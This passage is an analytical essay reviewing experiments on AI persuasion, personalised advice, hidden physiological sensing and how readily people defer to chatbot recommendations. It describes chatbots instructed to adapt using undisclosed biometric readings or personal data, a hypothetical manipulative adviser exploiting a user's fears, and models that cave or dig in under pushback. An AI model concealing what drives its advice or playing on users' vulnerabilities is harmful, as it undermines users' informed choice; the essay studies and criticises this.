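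Testing whether personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it; it is not enough that only the version with the data clearly differs from the baseline. The article originally reported a statistically significant difference between the two versions (P = 0.04), which many people cited as proof that personal data makes AI more persuasive. In September 2026, an *Author Correction* (2026) replaced that figure because of a calculation error. GPT-4's odds were 48.7% higher with the data than without, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal data out-argued humans without it. It cannot establish by itself that the data helped, but its best estimate is still a sizeable benefit, so it is weak evidence that the data did help.

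Salvi and colleagues also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, while its human opponents wrote more. Without personal data, GPT-4 was not detectably more persuasive than they were. This fits the later contest against expert debaters, in which AI lost its whole lead when it had to write at human length and speed. A debater with only two sentences gains more from knowing which point to raise than one who can write at length. Salvi and colleagues found almost no difference in style between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it, and they suspect that the version with the data raised different issues instead. The humans seemed to gain nothing from the six facts, but they had limited time to read them and work out how to use them.

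### Why larger experiments find so little

Larger experiments have found small effects of personalisation or none. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages on four political issues for 8,587 people. Some received a message that GPT-4 tailored to their demographic and political profile during the survey, and others received a general one. Both kinds were persuasive, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

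Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached the same result in two American experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's view in one of four ways: a general message, a message fitted to the person's traits and beliefs, a six-turn conversation, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out the person's own reasons for changing. The first three moved people by similar amounts, mostly between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, and the interview was often the weakest, although the team had expected each method to be more persuasive than the one before. The experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit from fitting the message to the person.

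Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods of personalisation in their study of 707 political issues, which was large enough to detect an effect of personalisation. They gave the model the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with such information and nine demographic and political facts, or used all of this information to pick the reply most likely to persuade. Personalisation increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence added about five times the average gain from personalisation.

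These results may not conflict with the debating contest. Salvi and colleagues' interval for the benefit of personal data includes effects close to zero, so their large estimate could be partly luck. If the benefit was real, message length could explain why it was larger in the debates. A long reply may happen to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, but a model limited to two sentences has to choose which arguments to include, and personal data could help it choose. This would also explain why the extra facts added so little in the long conversations of the larger study, but nobody has tested it by varying message length and personal data together.

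Another explanation is that a profile often changes the wording more than the argument. When Argyle and colleagues had a model summarize each text's main argument in a sentence, the summaries overlapped strongly whether or not GPT-4 had tailored the text to the reader. A person's age and party may also be poor guides to what would change her mind. A general-purpose model can also learn from her as they talk. If she objects to the cost of a policy, for example, the model can address that next, and a profile then adds little to what the conversation reveals.

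Other facts about a person might be more useful to a persuader. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political advertisements matched to people's personalities were more persuasive than unmatched ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings may conflict because experiments have used different kinds of information about people, from starting opinions to demographic data. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which conversations about people's own conspiracy theories cut their belief by about 21%, with effects that lasted two months. It is unclear how much the tailoring contributed, because that figure is the effect of the whole conversation and anyone arguing against a theory has to address that theory.

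In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with two critics that their result does not show that AI cannot personalise effectively, and said it might be a lower bound. The larger study, a year later, used newer models and more information about each person, and still found a benefit of less than one point. That makes a large benefit from profiles unlikely in political conversations, at least for the models of 2025. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that has read a user's messages for months and is advising her on her own life.

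### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to that situation in *Tailored to you* (September 2026). They asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, and analysed data from the 992 who finished. Each day had a topic, such as boundaries with someone who drains their energy or a difficult conversation they need to have. The researchers gave the chatbot no position to argue for and instructed it to let the user lead.

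Everyone first completed a long questionnaire about their personality, values, politics, work, hobbies and recent life events. The team then assigned them at random to one of three groups. The control group's chatbot had no information about them and no record of earlier conversations. The memory group's chatbot received a running summary of earlier conversations, and the survey group's received a summary of the questionnaire. The personalisation was noticeable, because the memory and survey groups both felt better known by their chatbot than the control group did.

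| Outcome | Over the five days | Effect of memory or survey data |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the chatbot | Rose in every group | None detected |
| Finding it competent and useful | Rose in every group | None detected |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | Measured once, at the end | None detected |
| Regret about sharing information or about decisions | Measured once, at the end | None detected |
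| Willingness to take its advice | Rose in every group | Lower at first in both personalised groups |
| Personal details in the user's messages | Rose in every group | Rose faster with memory |

In the test of impossible suggestions, participants had to propose new uses for a household object, and the team led them to believe that their bonus depended partly on proposing plausible ones. The AI offered ideas, some of them impossible. Neither personalised group accepted more of the impossible ideas than the control group did. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but accepting a plausible idea is not over-reliance, and this was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance.

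The lower willingness to take advice on the first day is weak evidence about how people react to being known. It is surprising, since a chatbot that knows someone should give her more suitable advice, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them before they have got acquainted. But the memory group had no earlier conversations on the first day, so its chatbot knew no more than the control group's did, and its users were still almost as reluctant as the survey group's. The team gives a better explanation in a footnote. Both personalised chatbots had extra instructions on how to personalise, including one to give very few generic answers, and these may have made the advice worse.

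Willingness to take advice rose by about 0.08 points a day in all three groups. It rose somewhat faster in the survey group, which had made up about half of its shortfall by the last day. Over four days the rise was about 0.32 points, nearly as much as the first-day gaps of 0.34 and 0.39, so repeated use mattered about as much as any personalisation the team tried. Some of the rise may come from the topics, since planning a difficult conversation invites advice more directly than describing an ideal relationship. The experiment also relied on what people said they would do. In a separate trial that tracked what people did, those with a personalised chatbot followed its advice slightly more often.

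Participants also rated how comfortable they would be seeking advice from different sources. By the end, after adjusting for their starting views, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot than an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group, which finished 0.30 points more comfortable with experts than the control group. It also finished 0.25 points more comfortable with friends, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, whereas one that remembers earlier conversations seems more like a friend and can replace one. They did not test this idea, and comfort with human advisers also fell in the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing.

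Random assignment supports the difference between the groups, but it can't show that talking to a chatbot caused the fall, because every group used one. If the fall is real, it makes users less free to check advice. The employee can still ring a friend who works in personnel, but she is less likely to do so if a week of talking to her assistant has made asking people for help feel awkward.

The experiment was designed to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. Its chatbots were also instructed not to speculate about the user beyond what she had said. The experiment is therefore somewhat reassuring about chatbots that use information from memory and questionnaires, but not about chatbots that draw their own conclusions about the user.

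### Wrong profiles and hidden sensors

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* argues that it is better to ask which kind of personalisation helps most, and by how much, than whether personalisation can help, because a persuader with personal data has more options than one without. This reasoning holds for a perfect persuader with correct data, who could always ignore the data and send the general message, but real systems sometimes have the facts wrong.

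Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested how tailoring charity appeals to the reader affects donations. In two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant saw six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could share a ten-cent bonus among them. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest. Some posts were for a general audience, some matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some matched a very different person, so an older, religious, conservative man might see a post written for a young, non-religious, liberal woman.

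In the first experiment, posts that matched the reader raised no more money than general ones, while mismatched posts raised slightly less. The overall effect of personalisation fell just short of significance in a check that allowed for the fixed budget. In the second, matched posts received 13.7% of the bonus each, general posts 11.1% and mismatched posts 11.0%. Matching therefore increased donations, by about a quarter of a cent per post, and mismatching did not measurably reduce them. The ratings were more consistent. In both experiments, readers found GPT-4.5's mismatched posts less persuasive than its general ones, but mismatching made no clear difference to the human-written posts. Perhaps GPT-4.5 used the profile more obviously than the human writers did, which would help when the profile was right and annoy readers when it was wrong.

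An assistant's record of its user can also be wrong, usually because it is out of date. The employee may have written in spring that she hated her industry and wanted to leave it, then changed her mind. An assistant that still assumes she is leaving may concentrate on the pay and hardly mention the reference. A reader can see that a charity post is meant for somebody else, but the employee may not notice this mistake because it affects what the assistant leaves out.

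A sensor avoids the problem of old information by measuring the person during the conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while they talked to GPT-4 Turbo. Each person held four spoken conversations in which the chatbot argued against an opinion the person had chosen. In two of them, the chatbot received the readings with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. The researchers revealed the sensing only after the second conversation.

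Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the readings (95% interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 cases with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%). The odds of such a move were 3.2 times as high with sensing, although the share only doubled. Opinions also moved 0.57 points further on average with sensing (interval 0.06 to 1.07).

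These effects are large for such a small experiment, and a bigger one may not reproduce them. It is also unclear whether the readings themselves caused them. With sensing on, the chatbot had both the readings and instructions to adapt. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off, and the conversations were slightly shorter. A more assertive chatbot may be more persuasive whether or not it has the readings. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all the replies that GPT-4 Turbo wrote with both readings and instructions, but in only 15% of those it wrote with the instructions alone. The readings therefore affected the replies, but this does not show that the chatbot identified anyone's emotions correctly. Giving it another person's readings with the same instructions would help test that.

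Once participants knew about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in the ratings fell to 0.33 points, but there was no clear evidence that its influence on their opinions had shrunk. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity may have contributed to the lower ratings. One participant reported knowing about the signals but being unable to tell what the chatbot was doing with them.

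### What the knowledge is for

Simchon and colleagues worry about a "manipulation machine" that infers people's personalities from what they read and targets their vulnerabilities. An adviser such as the interpretive doctor needs much of the same knowledge to serve a person's goals. Wei and colleagues point out that bodily signals can also help a coaching system respond to someone's stress or help a persuader exploit it.

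The most sensitive facts about a user are often the most relevant to good advice, which makes it hard to list the facts an assistant may and may not use. An adviser on the employee's side, knowing that she dreads lawsuits, would suggest that she ask for a better reference and four more weeks' pay without threatening to sue, while a manipulator would play on that fear by describing the witness box until she signed.

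The good adviser uses the fact to decide what to recommend, whereas the manipulator uses it only to decide how to persuade the employee. If she did not mind a dispute, the good adviser would recommend something different, perhaps a firm letter about her legal claims. The manipulator would still want her to sign and would look for another weakness. In the political experiments, the researchers had fixed the position in advance, so personal data could change only the presentation. The small effects therefore measure how useful such knowledge is to a persuader, not how much it improves advice. *Tailored to you* does not measure that improvement either, because it tested whether people would take the advice but not whether it suited them.

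This test has a limit, because good advisers also adapt their presentation. A doctor may explain the same treatment slowly to a frightened patient and with statistics to a biologist, and neither has reason to complain. It helps to apply the earlier test for warmth, which is whether the influence would last if the adviser explained it. The doctor's influence would survive saying "I am going slowly because this is a lot to take in," but an adviser would lose influence by saying "I am dwelling on the witness box because you told me that lawsuits make you ill."

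Explaining the influence conflicts with a common idea of good design. *Tailored to you* instructed its personalised chatbots to be subtle. A chatbot whose user liked quiet places was to recommend the library as a good, quiet spot, without explaining why it mentioned quiet. It was also told not to reveal directly that it had the questionnaire or the summaries. Subtlety makes conversation smoother, and few users want to hear the reason for every suggestion. The omission hardly matters when the assistant is recommending a library. With the severance offer, however, the employee would not know to correct the assumption that she wants to leave the industry, though doing so would take her only a sentence. Visible selection therefore requires an assistant to state at least the personal facts on which its recommendation depends.

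Argyle and colleagues' motivational interviews are mildly encouraging for advisers who want to learn about a user without steering her. The method comes from counselling and relies more on the person's own reasons than the other methods tested. It was also often the least persuasive, and in the immigration experiment it had no clear effect on opinions. Its weak influence makes it less risky for an adviser who wants the user to decide for herself, although GPT-4 was still using it to lead people towards a position the researchers had chosen.

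Using bodily signals is harder to defend, even when the purpose is kind. Simon's client knew that he could see her sobbing. The employee chooses to tell her assistant that lawsuits make her ill, and she can later say that she exaggerated. But she doesn't control how wide her pupils are, and she can't dispute what an assistant infers from them if it doesn't tell her.

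## Finding out whether users weigh the reasons or defer

An assistant that knows the employee well may give her better reasons, but the decision is hers only if she weighs them. If she asks her firm for four more weeks' pay on the assistant's recommendation, her letter will look the same whether she weighed its argument or deferred to it. Her own account may not show which she did either, because people do not always know what changed their minds.

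Experimenters can learn more by changing one thing at a time. They can give everyone the same advice but make the adviser seem better or worse, which should affect people who defer to advisers they trust but not people who weigh the reasons. They can also remove the reasons while keeping the adviser the same, which should affect only people who weigh them. Landes and colleagues suggest that people may also glance at the advice and accept it unless something looks wrong. Such people would still accept advice that came without reasons, but not advice with absurd reasons.

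| What the experimenter changes | People who weigh reasons | People who defer to a trusted adviser | People who accept whatever seems good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser seems worse | Move as much | Move less | Move as much |
| The reasons disappear | Move less | Move as much | Move as much |
| The reasons become absurd | Move less | May move as much | Move less |

### The uncle and the laptop

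Landes and colleagues made all three changes, using everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Participants in the UK used a 100-point slider, running from the selfish option to the altruistic one, to mark what the seller should do.

In the first study, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from ChatGPT and half that it came from Frederick Shields, "who holds a PhD in philosophy". People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The adviser's name made no detectable difference to this gap, although participants rated Shields as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, against 51.1 for ChatGPT) and, when the advice was altruistic, as more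 trustworthy. The study was small, so it could have missed a difference of about ten points between the two advisers.

The second study, with 490 people, gives stronger evidence. Participants answered a dilemma and then tried "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with instructions to be either helpful or useless. When one person asked how to deal with teammates who were not doing their share of the work, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the helpful version's at 38, on a scale from −50 to 50.

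Both versions then gave the same sensible advice about the original dilemma. Selfish advice moved answers further towards the selfish option than altruistic advice did, by 24 points among people who had used the helpful version and 29 points among people who had used the useless one. The difference could be chance, but if a bad record weakened the advice at all, it was probably by no more than about five points. Participants said that they were less willing to follow the useless version, yet its advice moved them just as much.

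The quiz-takers who caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer, by contrast, followed it less often afterwards. They may have had little except Claude's record to judge its answers by, whereas anyone can read four sentences about a laptop and see that they make sense. The employee is closer to the quiz-takers when she asks what the law is, and to Landes and colleagues' participants when she asks whether a quarrel with her firm is worth it.

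In the third study, 663 people received only selfish advice from AdviceAI. Some read good reasons for it. Others read a bare recommendation, padded with a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The rest read absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, or that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding good reasons did not move them detectably further. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to one piece of advice at a time, as long as it seems good enough. The researchers had not preregistered a prediction that absurd reasons would backfire, so that result needs to be replicated.

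This is the most direct evidence of deference to AI advice, but it has two weaknesses. First, the published averages imply that good reasons moved people by about 10 points rather than 7. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with good reasons doubling the effect of a bare recommendation. Second, the restated dilemma mentioned both prices, so a reader could see that the selfish option paid $100 more. If that changed her mind, she weighed a reason, even though AdviceAI never presented it as one. A better test would use a good reason that few people would think of on their own, like most of what the employee needs to know about her release.

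The study also shows why asking people whether reasons influenced them is a poor substitute for an experiment. Participants who read good reasons were more likely than those who read none to say the reasons made them rethink their answer, but their answers did not move detectably further.

### Advice with the argument cut out

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, ran a similar test with a much harsher dilemma. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. In May 2023, 1,269 Americans read a short exchange in which an adviser recommended pushing the stranger or not pushing him, and then said what they thought was right. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from a "moral advisor". Half of the participants also saw only the recommendation,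 because the researchers had removed every sentence of argument.

| Adviser and advice | Would push if advised to | Would push if advised not to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The advice had a very large effect, and the argument did not add to it. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers analysed only people who could later recall who had advised them and what the advice was. With about 160 people in each of the eight groups, the differences between the gaps could be due to chance.

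Arguments made the advice seem more plausible. Among participants who followed ChatGPT, those who had seen its argument rated the advice 4.31 out of 6 for plausibility, compared with 3.49 for those who had seen only the recommendation. Participants seem to have appreciated the argument but not needed it to follow the advice.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant, take any advice as a way out, and come up with the justification afterwards. This explanation is not specific to AI, and the "moral advisor" was just as influential as ChatGPT. Chatbots matter because they make such advice easy to get at any time.

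Deference therefore does not depend on persuasive advantage. In these experiments the AI persuaded people no more than a human adviser did, but many participants still seem to have taken its recommendation without needing its reasons.

How far this applies to the employee depends on how much her own views and interests weigh against the recommendation. Few people have a settled view on whether to push a stranger off a bridge, and the participants had nothing to lose by copying the adviser. The employee, by contrast, has her savings, her job reference and her fear of lawsuits to consider.

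### What people say they did afterwards

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 UK adults that tested whether people act on advice about their own lives. Each person talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025. Most discussed a personal problem with health, work or relationships, while a control group talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

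| Conversation | Said that they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| A personal problem, all versions of the chatbot | 75.6% |
| A personal problem, with personal information about the user | 77.7% |
| A personal problem, without personal information | 73.6% |
| A hobby or interest | 59.5% |

The main finding, that three quarters of people follow personal advice from AI, looks less striking beside the control group. In that group, the chatbot made suggestions about hobbies in roughly four in ten exchanges, and six in ten people said they had followed them. Evidently, many people will say they followed a chatbot's suggestion, whatever it was about.

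Subtracting the control figure does not give the true effect of the advice either. Unlike the active controls in the persuasion contests, people in this control group received advice too, and some of them may really have tried the new recipe or board game. The 16-point difference therefore measures how much more often people report following personal advice than hobby tips, not how much the advice changed what they did. If the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor to someone who had already booked an appointment, she could truthfully say she had followed its advice.

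Self-report adds to the uncertainty, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge. People may misremember or say what they think the researchers hope to hear. A yes-or-no question also counts following a little of the advice the same as following all of it. If the chatbot told someone to exercise three times a week, they could reasonably answer yes after one walk.

These problems have less effect on the comparison between the two versions of the chatbot, because both groups discussed personal problems and answered the same question. Personal information raised the reported rate by about 4 points, with a 95% interval from just above zero to 8. That agrees with the small effects of personalisation in the political experiments.

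The researchers also had a model rate how consequential the main piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse, and how long it would take to carry out. People reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, with no clear sign that they followed it less often than trivial advice. Those who described their problem as very severe followed the advice 62% of the time, the lowest rate for any level of severity.

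Luettgau and colleagues take this as a warning that users do not rely on AI any less when more is at stake. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited because the trial did not randomly assign the stakes. The advice was also mostly sound. The researchers used a second model to catch and replace harmful replies, and a review found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's replies had been potentially harmful. Users who follow sound advice on an important matter are not making a mistake. It would be worrying if they followed bad advice as readily as good advice when the stakes were high, but the trial could not ethically test that.

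The trial also cannot show whether people weighed the advice, because it did not vary the adviser's quality or the reasons. It does offer some hints, though they are all correlations. People who asked more questions and raised more objections were no more or less likely to follow the advice. The average length of the chatbot's messages was also unrelated to whether people followed it, although in the contests the amount a persuader said was closely linked to how far people's views moved. People more often followed advice that had surprised them, so they were not just choosing suggestions that confirmed their plans. However, a person's motivation could affect both how she talks to a chatbot and what she does later.

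Following the advice brought no more lasting benefit than a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no detectable difference. Every group talked to the chatbot, so the trial cannot show how people would have fared without it. General questionnaires on mood and health might also miss benefits such as a better CV. Within both groups, people who said they had followed the advice also reported feeling better, but people who act on suggestions may be more likely to improve anyway.

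### Half a step towards the recommendation

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a pension experiment in South Korea that measured how far people followed AI advice by observing their choices instead of asking them. The participants were 400 employees aged 35 to 55 who choose the investments in their workplace pensions and bear the risk. Each divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their choice. A bonus of up to 30,000 won depended on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation, so participants had a small financial incentive to choose carefully.

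The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, with 60% in high-risk products, or a conservative one from GPT-4o, with 20%. People who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up with 13.7 percentage points more in high-risk products than people who saw the conservative one. That is about 34% of the 40-point difference between the recommendations.

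To cover all eleven products at once, Choi and colleagues placed each person's portfolio on a line between the two recommendations:

position = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

A and C are the lists of percentages in the aggressive and conservative recommendations, and p is the person's own list. The dot means multiplying the two percentages for each product and adding up the results, and |A − C|² is the list of differences multiplied by itself in the same way. The conservative recommendation scores 0, the aggressive one scores 1, and a portfolio halfway between them scores 0.5. After adjusting for where people started, those who saw the aggressive recommendation scored 0.37 higher than those who saw the conservative one (95% interval 0.30 to 0.43). This difference would have been 1 if everyone had copied the recommendation and 0 if everyone had ignored it.

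After seeing the AI's recommendation, 81% of people revised their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, on average by about half of the suggested step. Much of the typical revision also went in directions the AI had not suggested. People seem to have treated the advice as one consideration among several, more so than in the trolley experiment, where participants nearly copied it.

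Moving partway toward a recommendation is still weak evidence that someone weighed the reasons for it. A careful investor might accept the case for more risk but keep a safe product that she understands. Another might settle between her own choice and the AI's, as people often do with human advisers, without considering why it recommended more risk. Some participants resisted the advice while holding a false belief about their own portfolio. When the researchers asked afterwards, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true for only 3%. Those who wrongly believed it moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, while the others moved 26%. The mistaken participants may have formed the belief later to justify ignoring the advice, but either way they are unlikely to have weighed it well.

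Choi and colleagues also tested the effect of reasons. Half of the participants saw a short paragraph explaining how the recommended portfolio balanced growth and stability. With the paragraph, 41% of the difference between the recommendations passed through, compared with 32% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. Influence did not detectably fall in any of the three experiments that removed the reasons. The estimated effect of reasons was positive in the pension and laptop experiments and negative in the trolley experiment, which is about what one would expect if reasons had a small effect or none. However, none of the experiments offered a very strong reason. A general paragraph about diversification gives a saver much less to think about than an employee would get from the news that her firm has paid two colleagues more.

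The participants could not see how arbitrary the recommendation was. The researchers gave both models the same table of products, asked each model 100 times, and used its most common answer. GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common answer 32 times and GPT-4o only 16. Each participant saw a single set of percentages, and which set they saw changed the risk they took on, with no detectable improvement in return for that risk. The models date from spring 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. But a user who asks once still sees only one of the answers she might have received, which is a problem for visible selection even if she weighs that answer carefully.

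*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that participants stayed partly anchored to their starting views after repeated arguments from AI. Those who changed their minds tended to trust AI more, which suggests deference, but they also tended to score higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, which suggests that they weighed the arguments. The group may have included people of both kinds.

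### Is AI a neutral expert?

People might defer to AI because they see it as an expert without a stake in the answer. Some evidence fits this. According to Landes and colleagues, a 2025 study by Dillion and others found that people rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. In the trolley experiment, people who followed the advice found the same wording more plausible when it was attributed to ChatGPT than to a "moral advisor".

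But the same people rated ChatGPT as having less moral authority, and in most studies where participants rate the adviser instead of the advice, they rate humans higher. In four studies with 2,604 people, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett found that participants particularly distrusted advisers who gave utilitarian advice, which would sacrifice some individuals for a greater total benefit. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future, according to the University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions*.

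This distrust does not seem to stop the advice from influencing people. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that, in a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI but still adjusted their judgements towards the AI's advice. A doctoral dissertation by Wolff found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advisers in any of its four studies. People's ratings of how helpful the advice was did predict whether they would revise an earlier decision. That fits the idea that people respond to whether advice seems good enough, whatever they think of its source.

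The belief that AI is a neutral expert therefore does not explain most of the deference in these experiments well. A survey that found falling trust in AI would not show that AI advice was losing its influence. The employee may sincerely say that she is skeptical of what chatbots tell her, and then ask for exactly the sum that hers suggested.

Labelling text as AI-made has had different effects in different settings. A 2023 experiment by Karinshak and colleagues found that people often considered AI-written messages in favour of vaccination more persuasive than human ones, except when they were labelled as AI-written. In the laptop and trolley experiments, the name of the adviser made no detectable difference. Esther Boissin's study, described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, found that conversations challenging people's conspiracy theories reduced belief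 whether or not people knew that they were talking to an AI.

The vaccination experiment used an older model and asked people how persuasive they found the messages, not whether they had changed their minds. Landes and colleagues' participants also rated the human adviser more highly but didn't follow his advice more. The results so far suggest that a label can lower people's opinion of a text without reducing its influence. In a conversation, a label can even increase the text's influence.

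### People argue less with a machine

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to an AI chatbot and others believed they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's view. Those who believed their partner was an AI raised fewer objections, used "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were persuaded more.

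Tomaino's explanation is that arguing is worthwhile only if the other side might change its mind. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said it could not really hold an opinion, or that its programming fixed its position. Arguing also makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens their resistance to persuasion. People who saw no point in arguing therefore had fewer reasons to draw on when resisting.

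The experiments tested this explanation by changing the conditions. When participants were told that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more and its advantage shrank. Tomaino reports the same result when participants had the goal of persuading their partner. The AI label gave no advantage when people received a one-way message. This fits the results for the vaccination messages and the laptop advice, which people also read without being able to reply. These results are good evidence for the mechanism, though the topics were trivial, and people may defend themselves more vigorously when a decision affects their own lives.

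This could add to the advantage that AI showed in the contests against debaters and canvassers. Nobody told participants in those contests whether their partner was human, so labeling did not contribute to the AI's lead. Everyday users know they are talking to an AI, so if Tomaino is right, they may resist less than the contest participants did, although an ordinary assistant may have no position for them to resist.

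Arguing less may sometimes help a user deliberate. Someone who answers every point with "yes, but" may only be defending a view she has never examined, and might gain more by listening. Holding back an objection does more harm when it contains something the adviser needs to know, such as the manager's promise of a reference if the employee signs. The employee might mention that promise to a solicitor without thinking, but keep it from an assistant because she assumes its answer won't change.

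Tomaino's participants were right to believe that their partner could not be persuaded, since the researchers had instructed it to argue for one side. That belief is less clearly true of assistants in ordinary use. When consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a model's answer to a business case, it defended the answer harder the more they pushed, according to MIT Sloan. Other models give way too easily, which is also a failure of openness. Users cannot easily tell in advance which kind they have, so those who assume that no assistant can be persuaded will sometimes give up influence they have.

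### "I understand your perspective"

Assistants often sound open whether or not they are. Dönmez and Falenska (2026) examined this in *I understand your perspective*, using posts from ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people state an opinion, invite others to change it, and mark the replies that succeed. They had three models answer thousands of posts on social and political questions, and compared the answers with human replies that had changed the poster's mind. The models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, were already old when the researchers ran them in December 2024.

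Software trained to detect social purposes in text checked the replies for nine of them, including sharing knowledge, offering support and expressing trust in the other person. Nearly every reply from all three models expressed trust, often in an opening phrase such as "I understand your perspective". Trust was the second rarest purpose in the successful human replies. Those replies stood out from unsuccessful ones mainly by sharing knowledge and pointing out similarities, and the models did both less often than the successful humans did.

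The researchers then showed paid readers 100 posts, each with a successful human reply and one from GPT-3.5-turbo. In 83% of cases, most readers thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. But they were guessing about somebody else, whereas the human reply had actually changed the poster's mind. The preference was about as strong when the human reply expressed trust too, so the expressions of understanding are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The readers may simply have liked the model's tidier prose.

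GPT-4, a later model, had a similar manner in conversation. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a study in which it tried to persuade people about choices such as becoming vegan. It agreed with them more often and used more pleasantries than human persuaders did, and people found the conversations more pleasant. The humans were better at asking questions to learn about the other person. An adviser has to ask such questions to understand someone, but can agree and exchange pleasantries without knowing anything about them.

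The results for GPT-4 and the three older models don't show how today's assistants behave, and Dönmez and Falenska studied single replies, in which a model had no chance to change its position. But a user can check for herself whether an assistant that sounds open really is. The employee could tell her assistant about the promised reference. If it replies that it understands and then repeats its recommendation without saying why the reference makes no difference, she has no evidence that it took the promise into account.

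## Auditing ordinary advice that nobody meant to be persuasive

When the employee asks her assistant whether to sign, it has no instructions about which answer to favour, unlike the AI persuaders in the contests. To find out how much an assistant pushes users toward an answer anyway, an auditor has to ask it ordinary questions without assigning it a side, then examine the replies.

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (*Spontaneous Persuasion*, 2026) audited assistants' ordinary answers for spontaneous persuasion, their term for persuasive techniques that appear although nobody asked the assistant to persuade. In their opening example, a student writes that depression is making it hard to finish assignments and asks what to do. The assistant replies that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode and that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40%, then suggests asking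 what help the college offers. The first figure is social proof, an appeal to what many other people do or feel, and the second is an appeal to evidence.

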